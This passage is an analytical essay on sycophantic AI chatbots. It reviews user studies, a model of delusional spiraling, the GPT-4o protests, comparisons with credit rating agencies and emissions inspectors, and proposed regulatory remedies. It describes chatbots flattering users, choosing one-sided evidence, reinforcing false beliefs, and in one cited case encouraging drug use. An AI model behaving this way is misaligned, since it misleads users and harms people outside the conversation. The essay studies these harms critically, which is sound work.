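Without a chatbot, people with opposite leanings ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart in their final choices. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, they were 0.22 standard deviations closer, with each group moving about 0.11 toward the other. The ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version left the two groups about as far apart as they were without a chatbot. It also reduced errors less than the ordinary version, though that difference was not always statistically significant.

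Few researchers expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82 percent predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

The likely explanation is that even slanted advice can contain something new. Suppose the café owner has thought only of reasons to open a second café. A chatbot that gives her three reasons in favor and two against is biased toward her plan, but the two against may be the only ones new to her. This would fit the gains in accuracy. Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that people had simply used the extra time to think, and found none.

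After each chat, participants said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. About 65 percent chose the same one. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Participants also found that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The choice had consequences for only a randomly selected 1 percent of participants, so they had little incentive to answer carefully.

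### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the dispute over demand for affirmation arises because the studies compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of sycophancy with more of it. A person could easily prefer approval to condemnation and still find heavy flattery tiresome.

In a third study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots. One affirmed the user, one was neutral and one challenged the user's reasoning. Participants then said which one they would most like to keep talking to.

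| Study | What people compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | approval or disapproval | stated likelihood of reuse 13% higher with approval |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | affirming, neutral or challenging | 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | typical sycophancy or more | 1.5 points fewer wanted the more sycophantic version again |

If users had chosen at random, about a third would have picked the affirming chatbot. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Even so, 45 percent of users preferred one of the other two chatbots. The neutral chatbot may also have sounded unusually flat, because the researchers used a second step to remove any validating language from its answers.

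The three results are consistent with users preferring a moderate amount of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that commercial chatbots may already be close to that amount. When they gave the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, all of them favored the user's leaning, but none as strongly as the more sycophantic version. If so, a company has little to gain by adding sycophancy. It might still lose users by removing it, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not test this because they offered no version more candid than the usual one.

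The kind of question matters as well. Few people's self-respect depends on how they split $3 with a stranger, but someone describing a quarrel is asking whether they behaved well. The chatbot also knows less about a quarrel, because it hears only one side. In the 30 tasks, it received a fairly complete description of the problem and could supply facts or arguments the participant had missed. Conlon and Schwardmann concede that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or pride is involved.

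They looked for such a pattern among their own tasks and found none. The chatbot moved people away from their leanings about as much on moral questions as on others. But the moral questions were about sharing money or paying for public goods, not about how the participants had treated their families.

Comparing an affirming chatbot with a neutral one also weakens part of the case against affirmation in quarrels. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation about a conflict, users of the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and were no less able to take that person's perspective. The experiment did not repeat Cheng and colleagues' questions about apologizing, so both results can be true. Still, the disapproving chatbot probably caused some of the effect in the live chats.

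### Flattery and one-sided evidence

An advisor can be sycophantic in its tone or in its choice of facts, and several experiments suggest that the choice of facts does more damage to people's judgment. Batista and Griffiths (2026) isolated the effect of choosing facts this way in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "add two each time".

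Each of the 557 participants guessed a rule and said how sure they were of it. A chatbot then showed them another sequence, and they could revise their guess. A participant who guessed "add two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, so they would learn nothing from it. The sequence 2, 8, 14 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
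|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Its users became slightly more confident, though about 94 percent of them were wrong. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and those who failed to find it tended to realize that they did not know it.

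The researchers told another group's chatbot to praise participants enthusiastically but gave it no instruction about which sequences to show. Of these participants, 11.8 percent found the rule, so open flattery did not make the chatbot any worse than its ordinary version.

The puzzle is abstract, and participants had little at stake. More people dropped out of the group that saw random sequences, which may have inflated that group's success rate. Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that the ordinary chatbot was worse than no help.

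Conlon and Schwardmann's data are consistent with this. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how far a chatbot moved people's choices, followed by agreement and then flattery. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found something similar in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme mainly by presenting facts one-sidedly, while participants enjoyed the conversations mainly for the validation. Participants also tended to see these chatbots as unbiased.

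Those chatbots were instructed to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the same experiments. This fits their own view that ordinary levels of sycophancy do limited harm to the average person.

If people enjoy the validation but the slanted facts mislead them, an advisor could in principle give better advice and keep most of its appeal. It could tell the café owner that her ambition is understandable and then set out the losses in full. No experiment has tested whether users would return to such an advisor as often as to one that simply agreed.

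### How a rational user could come to believe something false

Averages can hide rare but severe harm. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. It also cites reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. One man, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

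Such cases can't show how common the problem is, or whether a person would have become deluded anyway. Chandra and colleagues instead built a model to test whether sycophancy could produce a delusion in someone who reasons perfectly.

In the model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are. She starts undecided. In each round she voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth, and mentions one of them. The user then updates her belief by the laws of probability, assuming the chatbot picked the item at random.

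Each misleading item multiplies the odds a simulated user gives to the false view that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To go from even odds to 99 percent certainty, she has to hear 12 more misleading items than accurate ones. This almost never happened within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it happened to half of the simulated users when the chatbot always told them what they wanted to hear and invented evidence when necessary.

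Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced these spirals but did not end them. Suppose it always picks whichever of two true items better supports the view the user voices. When she voices the false view, it can support her unless both items point toward the truth, so it misleads her 64 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when she voices the correct view. Once she is more than about 71 percent confident in the false view, most of what she hears supports it, and she tends to become more confident in it.

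Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped without solving the problem, even when she reasoned correctly about its possible motives.

The model shows that a person can be misled without being foolish or ill, but it can't be used to estimate how many people are. Its numbers are plausible guesses, and its user has no other source of information. A real person may have a doctor, a newspaper or a skeptical sister, and is in more danger if the chatbot replaces them.

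### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues examined whether that replacement begins to happen. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which affirmation could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

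By the end of the study, users of the affirming chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the neutral chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this partly to the contrast with a chatbot that made users feel nearly as well understood as the people around them did, and took no effort.

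These effects are small. The affirming chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others, make them less humble about their opinions, or make them feel less understood by other people. The result for social satisfaction is also more tentative because that measure was planned as exploratory.

Three weeks is long for an experiment but short compared with how long people use these products. The chatbots also had no memory of past conversations, which many commercial ones now have. The effects might grow over months as people come to rely on the chatbot, or fade as its praise becomes predictable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, which is mildly reassuring. But people choose how much to use AI, so the pattern doesn't show that experience protects them.

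### Harm to people outside the conversation

Bad advice can also affect people who didn't ask for it. The sister-in-law in the pregnancy story never sees what the chatbot said about her. In Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes, participants read a reply and then wrote a message to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who read an approving one.

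The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their affirming chatbot gave advice more focused on the user and less considerate of others.

The same could happen outside personal quarrels. If a chatbot encourages the café owner to expand, she may lose her savings, her new staff their jobs, and her landlord the rent. The staff and landlord can't cancel her subscription, so market pressure from dissatisfied users would do little for them, even if users eventually learned to value candor.

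The evidence on third parties is limited, however. The messages went to imaginary people, and none of these studies collected reports from the user's friend, partner or colleague on whether anything had changed. A chatbot that pressed every user to apologize would also be unfair to those who don't owe an apology.

### The protests over GPT-4o

The strongest sign that some people care a great deal about a chatbot's manner is how users reacted when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025. So many objected that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. Users protested again when it retired GPT-4o for good in early 2026, and some tried to build their own substitutes, which takes far more effort than answering a survey.

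It is harder to say why users wanted to keep GPT-4o. It was warm and familiar, and people had adapted their habits and writing to it. Someone who misses its humor or its style in fiction may not want it to approve of bad plans. People also tend to resent losing something they already have, even if they would not have paid much to acquire it.

The protesters were probably a small minority too. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because users of the free version could no longer choose it. And 0.1 percent of hundreds of millions of users is still several hundred thousand people.

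In April 2025, users had made the opposite complaint about the same model, protesting within days of an update that it flattered them too much. One would expect both protests if most people want some warmth but dislike too much, and a minority want much more than the rest.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found a similar division in posts and comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Constant praise irritated many users, and some tested the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas or posed as someone else to see whether its opinion changed. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out affirmation and said it helped them. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing affirmation entirely may be a mistake. Their sample doesn't measure how common each group is,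 because people with strong feelings are most likely to post and the researchers searched for words related to sycophancy.

### What users do with their money

None of these studies observed people canceling a subscription or switching to a rival because a chatbot was too candid or too flattering. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to make a choice that cost them nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann gave the choice a small consequence but did not charge for it.

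The closest thing to commercial evidence is a live test OpenAI ran in April 2025, in which users were more likely to return daily to the version that proved too sycophantic. The test measured how people used the actual product, but it was brief, that version differed from the other versions in more than sycophancy, and the public knows the result only from employees' accounts to the New York Times. It also doesn't show whether the same users would have stayed for a year or paid more.

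The change to GPT-5, a less validating model, was a rough test of whether users would leave if ChatGPT affirmed them less. Conlon and Schwardmann cite OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly users in February 2026, six months after the change, so ChatGPT evidently survived it. But OpenAI had released newer models by then, and nobody outside the company can tell how many more users it would have had with a more affirming model.

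Even a weak preference for affirmation could be worth a lot of money. Suppose 90 percent of subscribers renew each month at $20. The average subscriber then stays ten months and pays $200. If a little more affirmation raised renewals to 91 percent, the average subscriber would stay about eleven months and pay $222, which is 11 percent more. An experiment with a thousand participants would probably miss a one-point difference in renewals. A company with millions of subscribers could measure it by giving two versions of the advisor to random groups and waiting a few months.

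## Where the comparison between rating agencies and AI advisors holds and fails

An AI company has a reason to please its users if doing so raises renewals even slightly, much as a rating agency has a reason to please the issuers who pay its fees. But the two businesses differ in who relies on the judgment and who bears the losses when it is wrong. Suppose a founder needs $200,000 to start a business that delivers lunches to offices. She has saved $50,000 and hopes to borrow the rest. She first asks a chatbot privately whether the plan is sound. A month later, she asks it for a written assessment to show a lender.

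| | Issuer-paid rating | Founder asks privately | Founder shows the answer to a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | the issuer | the founder, or advertisers | the founder, or advertisers |
| Who is judged? | the issuer | the founder | the founder |
| Who reads the verdict? | investors | the founder | the lender |
| Who bears the loss? | investors | the founder, later, and people outside the chat | the lender and the founder |
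| Do errors come to light? | defaults are public, but may take years | rarely, except to the founder | the lender sees missed payments |
| Does the law require the verdict? | rarely outright, but many rules reward a high rating | no | no |
| How easily can the payer switch? | there are few large agencies, and investors may take a change as a sign of trouble | within minutes, often for free | within minutes, often for free |

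Only the lender case closely matches the issuer-pays model, because the person who wants a good verdict pays for it and someone else relies on it.

### The user as both issuer and investor

When the founder asks an AI advisor privately, she resembles an issuer because the plan is hers and she hopes for approval. She is also the investor, because she will risk her savings based partly on the answer. An inflated rating lets an issuer borrow more cheaply at investors' expense, whereas an inflated verdict only pleases the founder briefly and may cost her $50,000.

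Her conflict of interest is milder than an issuer's because she has a strong reason to want the truth. But, like the café owner, she enjoys the answer long before she suffers any loss from it. If her business later fails, the AI company is unlikely to have data linking the failure to the answer.

Part of the loss also falls on other people. If the business fails and the lender receives $30,000 from the sale of the equipment, the lender loses $120,000 and the founder loses $50,000. Even a founder who weighed her own interests perfectly might ignore the lender's loss.

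An AI company has no reason to bend an answer for an individual subscriber. Unlike the few banks that dominated structured securities, she might bring in only $200 before she cancels. Her approval matters to the company only when combined with that of millions of others, through training and the choice of which version to release. The resulting bias affects the answers everyone gets, including people who would rather hear doubts. A software company that rents a model for a popular app is more like one of the banks, because losing its business could cost the AI company a lot of money.

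A single user can't do much to punish bad advice. Investors who catch an agency inflating ratings may stop trusting all its ratings, but a founder who blames her chatbot can only cancel her own subscription. OpenAI withdrew a model in April 2025 only after a mass protest.

### The assessment for the lender

Once the founder applies for the loan, she benefits from a favorable verdict whether or not it is true. As issuers did with rating agencies, she can ask several chatbots and show the lender only the most favorable answer, and the lender can't tell how many she asked. She can also rewrite the plan until the chatbot stops objecting, as banks did with the slices of their deals. Some of her changes may improve the plan, such as finding a second supplier, but others may only improve how it is described.

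The AI company, however, earns no extra fee if the lender approves the application, and it may not know the application exists, so it lacks the rating agency's reason to favor this client on this deal. But preference training may already have made its model too agreeable, and the founder can pass the model's answer on to someone who never saw the conversation.

The lender is in some ways better protected than a bond investor. It gains no regulatory advantage by accepting the chatbot's verdict, whereas a fund manager may have to follow a rating he distrusts. The lender can also submit the plan to its own chatbot as a stranger's work, at almost no cost. The second chatbot won't detect false sales figures supplied by the founder, but she no longer chooses the advisor or words the question.

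### Why a user who wants the truth may reward agreement

Even in the private case, a founder who wants only the truth may get slanted advice. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) shows why with a model of news, which people read themselves and support with their money or attention. Readers in the model want accurate reports and get no pleasure from having their opinions confirmed. But they can't observe how good a news source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports seem plausible. A source that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to slant its reports toward what its readers already believe.

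News sources can do this without lying. Gentzkow and Shapiro open with the example of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News, the New York Times and Al Jazeera chose different details and gave very different impressions of it.

The same reasoning applies to the founder. Suppose she is 80 percent sure that her plan is good. A skilled advisor judges plans correctly 90 percent of the time, while an unskilled one guesses and approves half of them. She gives even odds on which kind she has. Now imagine 1,000 founders in her position, 800 of them with good plans, and suppose that every advisor reports its honest judgment:

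| Advisor's answer | From skilled advisors | From unskilled advisors | Chance that the advisor is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that the plan is good | 370 | 250 | 60% |
| Warns that it is bad | 130 | 250 | 34% |

The skilled advisors approve 360 of their 400 good plans and, by mistake, 10 of their 100 bad ones, or 370 in total. They warn the other 130 founders. So a warning lowers the founder's trust in the advisor's skill from 50 to 34 percent, while approval raises it to 60 percent.

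Her reasoning is sound. Most plans in her position are good, so an advisor that calls one bad is more likely to be guessing. The warning lowers her confidence in the plan from 80 to 63 percent, but she still thinks it is probably good, and she now has less reason to consult this advisor again.

How the advisor's answer changes her trust in it depends on how sure she was of the plan. If she had given the plan even odds, her trust would have stayed at 50 percent whether the advisor warned her or agreed with her. If she had been 95 percent sure, a warning would have lowered her trust to 22 percent. So the people who most need a warning, those very confident in a bad plan, are the most likely to dismiss the advisor who gives one.

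A company that keeps users by seeming competent can therefore gain by making its advisor more agreeable. Even if users learn to discount the agreement, some bias may remain. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers understand that news sources are tempted to agree with them, but some bias remains and can leave both readers and sources worse off.

Some evidence suggests that users don't notice the bias. Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust* cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which participants rated sycophantic and objective answers as equally neutral. Schneier blames sycophancy on decisions companies make for profit. The model allows a less deliberate explanation, since a company that kept whichever version users considered most competent could end up with a flattering one.

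Users trusted approving chatbots more, but it is unclear whether they were judging competence or enjoying the approval. An experiment could test this by quickly showing users whether the advice was right. If they had taken agreement as a sign of competence, their preference for it should shrink, but if they mainly enjoyed the approval, much of the preference should remain.

### What feedback about outcomes changes

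In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, bias is lower when readers are more likely to learn the truth from another source. Suppose the founder eventually learns for certain whether the plan was good. She then puts the chance that her advisor is skilled at 64 percent if its answer was right and 17 percent if it was wrong, whether or not it agreed with her.

Consider a skilled advisor that judges the plan to be bad. Allowing for the fact that most plans are good, that judgment has a 69 percent chance of being right. The founder's average trust afterwards depends on what the advisor tells her and on whether she learns the outcome:

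| Advisor's answer | She never learns the outcome | She always learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Warns her | 34% | 50% |
| Agrees with her anyway | 60% | 31% |

Honesty lowers the user's trust in the advisor by 26 points if she never learns the outcome, but raises it by 18 points if she always does. It increases trust on average only when her chance of learning the outcome is above 58 percent.

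That calculation assumes that she can learn the outcome even if she takes the advice and drops the plan. But she would probably never find out whether the business would have failed, so a useful warning would leave her trust at 34 percent. If she can learn the outcome only when a plan goes ahead, she must find out how those plans turn out about 90 percent of the time for honesty to benefit the advisor.

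Rating agencies get better feedback than AI advisors. A company may sell a bond even with a low rating, so investors can discover when ratings were too low as well as too high. Anyone can also compare thousands of published ratings with later defaults, but private chats leave no such public record. An AI advisor's pull toward agreeing with the user should be weakest on questions the user can check within minutes, such as whether a spreadsheet formula works, and stronger on business plans and quarrels.

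### Financial advisers who back their clients' mistakes

Financial advisers are a closer parallel to the private chat than rating agencies are, because the client pays for the advice, reads it and bears the loss. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained people to advisers to pose as clients. Some said they wanted to buy whatever had recently gone up, a mistake that generates business for an adviser. Others said they held a lot of stock in a single company, or a sensible mix of index funds, which follow the market and charge very low fees.

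The advisers generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and often reinforced mistakes that benefited the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even on clients who already had cheap, well-diversified investments.

The clients were playing assigned roles, so the differences in advice can't be due to different kinds of people choosing different advisers. The study shows that advice can be bad even when the person who pays for it is the one who loses. The advisers agreed with clients' bad ideas and argued against good ones when doing so earned them money, so they were not simply flattering people.

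A financial adviser's income can depend directly on the recommendation. If an adviser moves a client's $100,000 from a fund that charges 0.1 percent a year to one that charges 1 percent, the client pays $900 more a year, and the adviser may receive part of it. But the founder's chatbot subscription costs the same whether or not she starts the business. The comparison would be closer if the AI company also earned a commission on loans it recommended.

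The problem may be worse when clients know little about the subject. In a statement for a US House committee, Schoar argued that an honest adviser may struggle to compete when many clients know little about finance, because less scrupulous rivals can attract them with exaggerated claims. The founder is in much the same position as those clients when she compares a cautious chatbot with an enthusiastic one.

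### Emissions inspectors and their rivals

In New York, private garages test cars' emissions, and the state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage can't attract drivers with a cheaper test, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*.

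A garage earns very little from the test itself, just as an AI company earns very little from a single answer. Most of the money comes from repeat business. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee would spend an estimated $2,200 a year on service and repairs, about half of which is typically gross profit. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Inspectors mostly earned hourly wages, and bribes seem to have been rare, so the garage's business interests probably explain the leniency.

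On average, 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood. That amounts to roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect was small, but it appeared where a garage had both a reason and an opportunity to cheat:

| Comparison | Rise in the pass rate for each nearby rival |
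|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000, whose tests were easier to manipulate | 0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about zero |
| Garages in their first year | 0.29 points |
| Established garages | 0.07 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switched garages less often | no significant rise |

Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city or a utility, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more facilities nearby.

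Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. They also inferred cheating from pass rates because they could not observe it. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all these comparisons. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder also found signs of manipulation. When a state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

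Like AI advisors, vehicle emissions inspectors depend on repeat customers, and their leniency harms people who breathe the air rather than the driver who pays. The main difference is that the law requires the emissions test, so a driver wants the certificate and has little use for a strict inspector. A founder can ignore her chatbot's opinion, so she would ask for it privately only to get information, encouragement or both.

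### When competition helps

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition between independent news sources can reduce bias because readers want the truth and a rival's report helps them find it. The inspectors' results differ because drivers want to pass, and they can try a rival garage if they fail.

The founder could use a second chatbot in either way. In the private case, suppose two advisors with independent errors both warn her. Her confidence in the plan falls to 42 percent, compared with 63 percent after one warning. Her trust in the first advisor's skill recovers from 34 to 44 percent, because the second warning makes the first look less like a guess. The benefit is smaller if the advisors share a bias, which is a concern because every model Conlon and Schwardmann tried favored the user's leaning.

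When she needs an assessment for the lender, she can instead keep asking advisors until one approves her plan. In the same example, an advisor of unknown skill approves a bad plan 30 percent of the time. If she asks five, the chance that at least one approves rises to 83 percent, and the lender sees only the approval.

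## Changing the incentives of companies that sell AI advice

A second advisor protects the founder only if it has less reason to flatter her than the first does. An AI company's reasons to flatter depend on what it trains its model on, how it chooses which version to release, who pays it, and what it loses when its advice is bad.

In a 2025 brief for Georgetown Law, three former US consumer protection officials proposed ways to change these incentives. That December, 42 state attorneys general asked 13 AI companies for some of the same changes, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). The history of credit ratings suggests other changes.

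| Remedy | Closest rating reform | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growth teams and retention data out of training | separating analysts from sales staff | Georgetown Law and the attorneys general, for safety decisions; inference for other advice |
| Let someone other than the user pay, and limit advertising | investor-pays, Franken's plan | inference, apart from a California bill on advertising to children |
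| Add a second answer from a model that hasn't heard the user's opinion, or rotate models | the EU's two-rating and rotation rules | inference |
| Impose liability, with duties of care or loyalty | Dodd-Frank, the Australian ruling, Europe's right to damages | state laws and lawsuits for care; inference for loyalty |
| Publish sycophancy rates and let users set defaults | disclosure of ratings and methods | Georgetown Law for publication; LaMontagne for settings |

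### Keeping growth data out of training

An AI company could keep its growth staff, and its data on which users return or cancel, out of decisions about how the model answers. Engineers would train the model on measures of quality other than retention, and the people choosing which version to release would not know which one users returned to most.

The attorneys general made a narrower request, that companies "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. The wording matches one of Georgetown Law's proposals from the month before. A company could comply and still use retention data to choose a model version that praises weak business plans, as long as its managers didn't consider such praise a safety matter. Such letters also have no legal force.

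Georgetown Law also proposed naming an executive responsible for sycophancy, tying performance reviews to safety, and making sure that executives' pay does not reward using flattery to keep users at the expense of safety. European regulators similarly barred rating agencies from linking analysts' pay to revenue from the clients they rate. The SEC's separation of analysts from sales had no visible effect in the short term.

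The separation might work better at an AI company. A rating analyst can learn in casual conversation which client is important, but a model learns only from the signals engineers give it, and an inspector could ask for a list of them. The inspector would also need to see how the company chooses among finished versions. In the earlier example, a company released whichever of five versions users returned to most, and that version was 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the typical one. Removing retention data from training would not change that. If another team first cut the five versions to two without considering return rates or flattery, and growth managers then chose between those two, the difference would fall to 0.28 standard deviations.

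Even with complete separation, the training data would still reflect the raters' own preference for agreement. Separation would also fail if the people who noticed a problem couldn't stop a release, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

Return rates also contain useful information, because people stop using a chatbot that gives them wrong answers. A company could instead ask users some months later how its advice turned out. Many would not reply, and those who had dropped a plan could not say whether it would have worked, but the replies would depend less than return rates do on how pleasant the conversation was.

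### Letting someone else pay

A flat fee by itself does little to change a company's incentives, because most subscriptions already have one and users can cancel them. A longer contract with a different payer would make the company depend less on the user's approval.

Suppose a city buys advice for 1,000 small businesses at $240 each a year, on a three-year contract worth $720,000. An owner who resents a warning can stop using the service, but the company loses no income until the contract ends. The company's incentives depend on how the city decides whether to renew the contract. If the city counts logins, the company still has much the same reason to please the owners. If the city checks how the businesses did, giving candid advice may help the company win the next contract.

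The record of investor-paid ratings shows that the main risk of changing who pays is that the new payer also has an interest in the result. Insurers often prefer high ratings, and insurance regulators were lenient with insurers even after hiring their own assessor. Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when a central fund paid them, but that was one of four changes made at the same time.

An employer is a good payer for advice about contracts, because it loses money if an assistant approves a bad one, but a poor payer for advice about whether an employee should complain about unpaid overtime. A health insurer gains if a customer stops smoking but may save money if she skips an expensive scan. Bias toward the payer could be worse for her than flattery, because she has less reason to suspect it. The ideal payer would lose money when the user gets bad advice and have no other stake in the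 answer. A public body might come closest, except when the user wants to know whether to appeal against one of its decisions.

Limits on advertising would weaken a different incentive, which is to get users to visit more often. Advertising income grows with each visit, while a subscriber pays the same for one conversation or a hundred. But a company without advertising would depend more on renewals, which also reward flattery, and it might stop serving people who can't pay.

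The evidence better supports banning commissions, such as one on the founder's loan, because the financial advisers in Mullainathan and colleagues' study pushed funds with higher fees. Lawmakers have so far focused on children. A June 2026 version of California's SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots, would have required companies to prevent product advertising during children's chats, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

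### A second answer from a model that hasn't heard the user's opinion

When the café owner asks about her plan, the service could also send the facts to a second model but leave out her name, her hopes and any stored notes about her. The second model would assess the plan as if it came from a stranger, and she would see both models' answers.

In an invented example, the first advisor knows what users hope to hear and fails to warn them about 60 percent of bad plans. It also wrongly warns about 5 percent of good ones. The second, blind advisor misses 30 percent of bad plans and wrongly warns about 20 percent of good ones. If their errors are independent, 1,000 users with 800 good plans and 200 bad ones would get these warnings:

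| | Bad plans with a warning | Good plans with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| First advisor only | 80 | 40 |
| At least one of the two | 164 | 192 |

The second answer doubles the number of bad plans that receive a warning, but it also increases the number of good plans that receive one almost fivefold. Users would therefore need the reasons behind each warning. If the two advisors tend to miss the same flaws, the second adds fewer warnings about bad plans. In the worst case, the first would miss everything the second misses, and the pair would still warn about 140 of the 200 bad plans.

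Some evidence supports hiding the user's opinion. Participants in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle did best when the chatbot ignored their guess, and profiles of users made the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment more sycophantic. The worst of those models often agreed inappropriately even without a profile, but the users' messages still contained their opinions, and removing those too might help more.

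The EU's two-rating rule is the nearest equivalent, but it cannot stop an issuer from asking a third agency and hiding the lowest rating. A user who wants the truth has no reason to hide an answer from herself, but she may trust only the answer she likes.

Rotation would send a user's questions to different companies' models in turn. In the earlier example, slightly more affirmation earned a company $22 more per subscriber. If a service divided its subscription income equally among four model companies, a company whose flattery produced the same gain would get at most $5.50 of it. But the service would still profit from renewals and could drop the strictest model, so someone other than the service would have to choose the models, as Franken's board would have chosen agencies.

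Europe's rotation rule offers no evidence on whether rotating models would work, because it never forced an issuer to change agencies. A new model would need some background, much as a new agency might need its predecessor's file. It should have the café's accounts, but a note about the owner's childhood dream of a chain would pass on the bias that rotation is meant to interrupt. Rotation also can't remove a bias that the models share.

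### Liability and duties of care or loyalty

The café owner pays $240 a year and could lose $60,000, which is 250 times as much. If one in 250 subscribers won that much in damages each year, the payouts would use up all the company's subscription income. Rating agencies faced a similar imbalance in 2010 and halted a market by refusing to let issuers cite their ratings. An AI company can't do that, but it could add warnings to every answer or refuse to discuss business plans.

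The history of credit rating agencies suggests that the legal standard matters as much as the size of the damages. Dodd-Frank may have made agencies more defensive, whereas the Australian court asked whether the agency had done competent work.

A court applying a duty of care to a company that sells AI advice could ask whether the company had tested its model for sycophancy before release and acted on the results. A company could meet this standard without discouraging every risky plan, especially if the court also treated needless discouragement as a fault. Europe's rule is similarly two-sided, since it lets issuers as well as investors sue.

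A user would often have better evidence than an investor did, because she has a transcript of the advice. Proving that the advice caused her loss would be harder. If the AI encouraged her to open a second café, for example, she may have wanted to open it anyway, and it may have failed because the street outside was closed for repairs.

A duty of loyalty would require the company to put the user's interests ahead of its own. In July 2023, the SEC proposed a similar rule for brokers and investment advisers. It would have stopped them from using predictive analytics, including AI, to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investors, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and would have to issue a new one if it returned to the subject (the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the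 Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025)). The rule never took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. It also would not have covered a general chatbot whose maker was neither a broker nor an investment adviser.

Disloyalty is hard to prove because users may return to a chatbot for its flattery, its usefulness or both. Prosecutors would probably need internal messages like those in which S&P's staff discussed losing deals. A duty owed only to the user would also not protect her lender or her staff.

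### The law on sycophantic chatbots

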